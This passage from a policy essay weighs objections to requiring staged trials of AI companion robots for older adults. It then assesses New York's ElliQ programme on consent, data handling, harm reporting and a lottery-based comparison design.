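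The hardest objection to answer is that other social programmes faced no such test. England recruited link workers nationally and evaluated them afterwards, and the study by Wilding and colleagues found no effect on isolation. New York's senior centres and friendly visitors presumably never had to pass four stages either. It would be unfair to hold machines to a higher standard out of distaste for them. But a companion may reduce human contact, which a bingo night provides, and it records people in their homes. These differences justify some extra caution, including the safety tests and contact diaries. Agencies should require a comparison group for new human services as well, and the three-group trial described earlier would test both kinds of service at once.

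Wilding and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the areas of England with the greatest reported need had the fewest link workers. Allocating AI companions by lottery among eligible applicants prevents some of this mismatch, but only if the agency also finds applicants in the areas with the greatest need.

Small agencies cannot afford their own trials and should not have to run them. A county with 20 devices has too few to detect a realistic effect. It can contribute its 20 recipients to a statewide lottery, or rely on another agency's trial if the product does the same things and the clients are similar. It would still need to see the Stage 1 results, check consent locally and report harms. Texas has a possible model at the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB), where the Sealy Center on Aging has announced an Age-Tech Initiative that brings together experts to evaluate technology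 for older people. UTMB (2026) was recruiting older adults for its ElliQ study in October. The study's eight weeks at home are about right for Stage 2 but too short for Stage 3.

Together, these objections support quick, reversible access by lottery, but none supports a permanent programme justified mainly by evidence that recipients like it.

### New York's programme, stage by stage

New York would pass part of Stage 1. ElliQ does not look human, and Skuler says it regularly reminds users that it is not a person. But the state's public claims include no comparison, and the 95% figure has no settled meaning. The published accounts describe no independent conversation tests. According to Hoodline, the maker says ElliQ does not automatically call emergency services but prompts users to contact carers. Recipients like Dorothy Elicati, who fell and got help through the robot, may expect more,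 so the written claim should state this limit.

The state's data plan also needs work. In the New York Times article that The Star carried, Skuler said that ElliQ remembers every exchange with its user, and State Senator Kristen Gonzalez said the government must explain how it stores, protects and uses the data. Broadbent and colleagues report that users agree to data sharing through the privacy policy and terms of service. Agreement obtained this way would not pass a consent check that requires 36 of 40 people to know what the device records.

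The programme does better on Stage 2. Hundreds of people have lived with the robot, case managers screened them, and the devices clearly work in ordinary homes. Elicati told Fry that she sometimes has to repeat herself and that the robot interrupts when visitors mention its name. A pilot should find faults like these. However, there is no public count of harms or of people who gave the robot up.

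New York skipped Stage 3. By mid-2024, about two years after launch, the programme had left its pilot phase and become a recurring budget item without ever having a comparison group. Under this standard, current users would keep their robots, but the state would place new ones only by lottery and stop citing the 95% figure.

It could still run Stage 3 cheaply. Hoodline reported in March 2026 that about 150 of the state's 900 robots had not yet reached anyone and that people were on waiting lists. If 300 eligible people applied, a lottery for those 150 robots could detect an effect as small as about 0.32 standard deviations, but the true effect is probably smaller. More robots will become available, because the agency's average client is 83 and some recipients will die or move into care each year. If a fifth of the robots came back annually and the state allocated those by lottery too, it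 would have allocated about 510 this way after two years. With as many people still waiting as a comparison group, the state could detect an effect as small as about 0.18.
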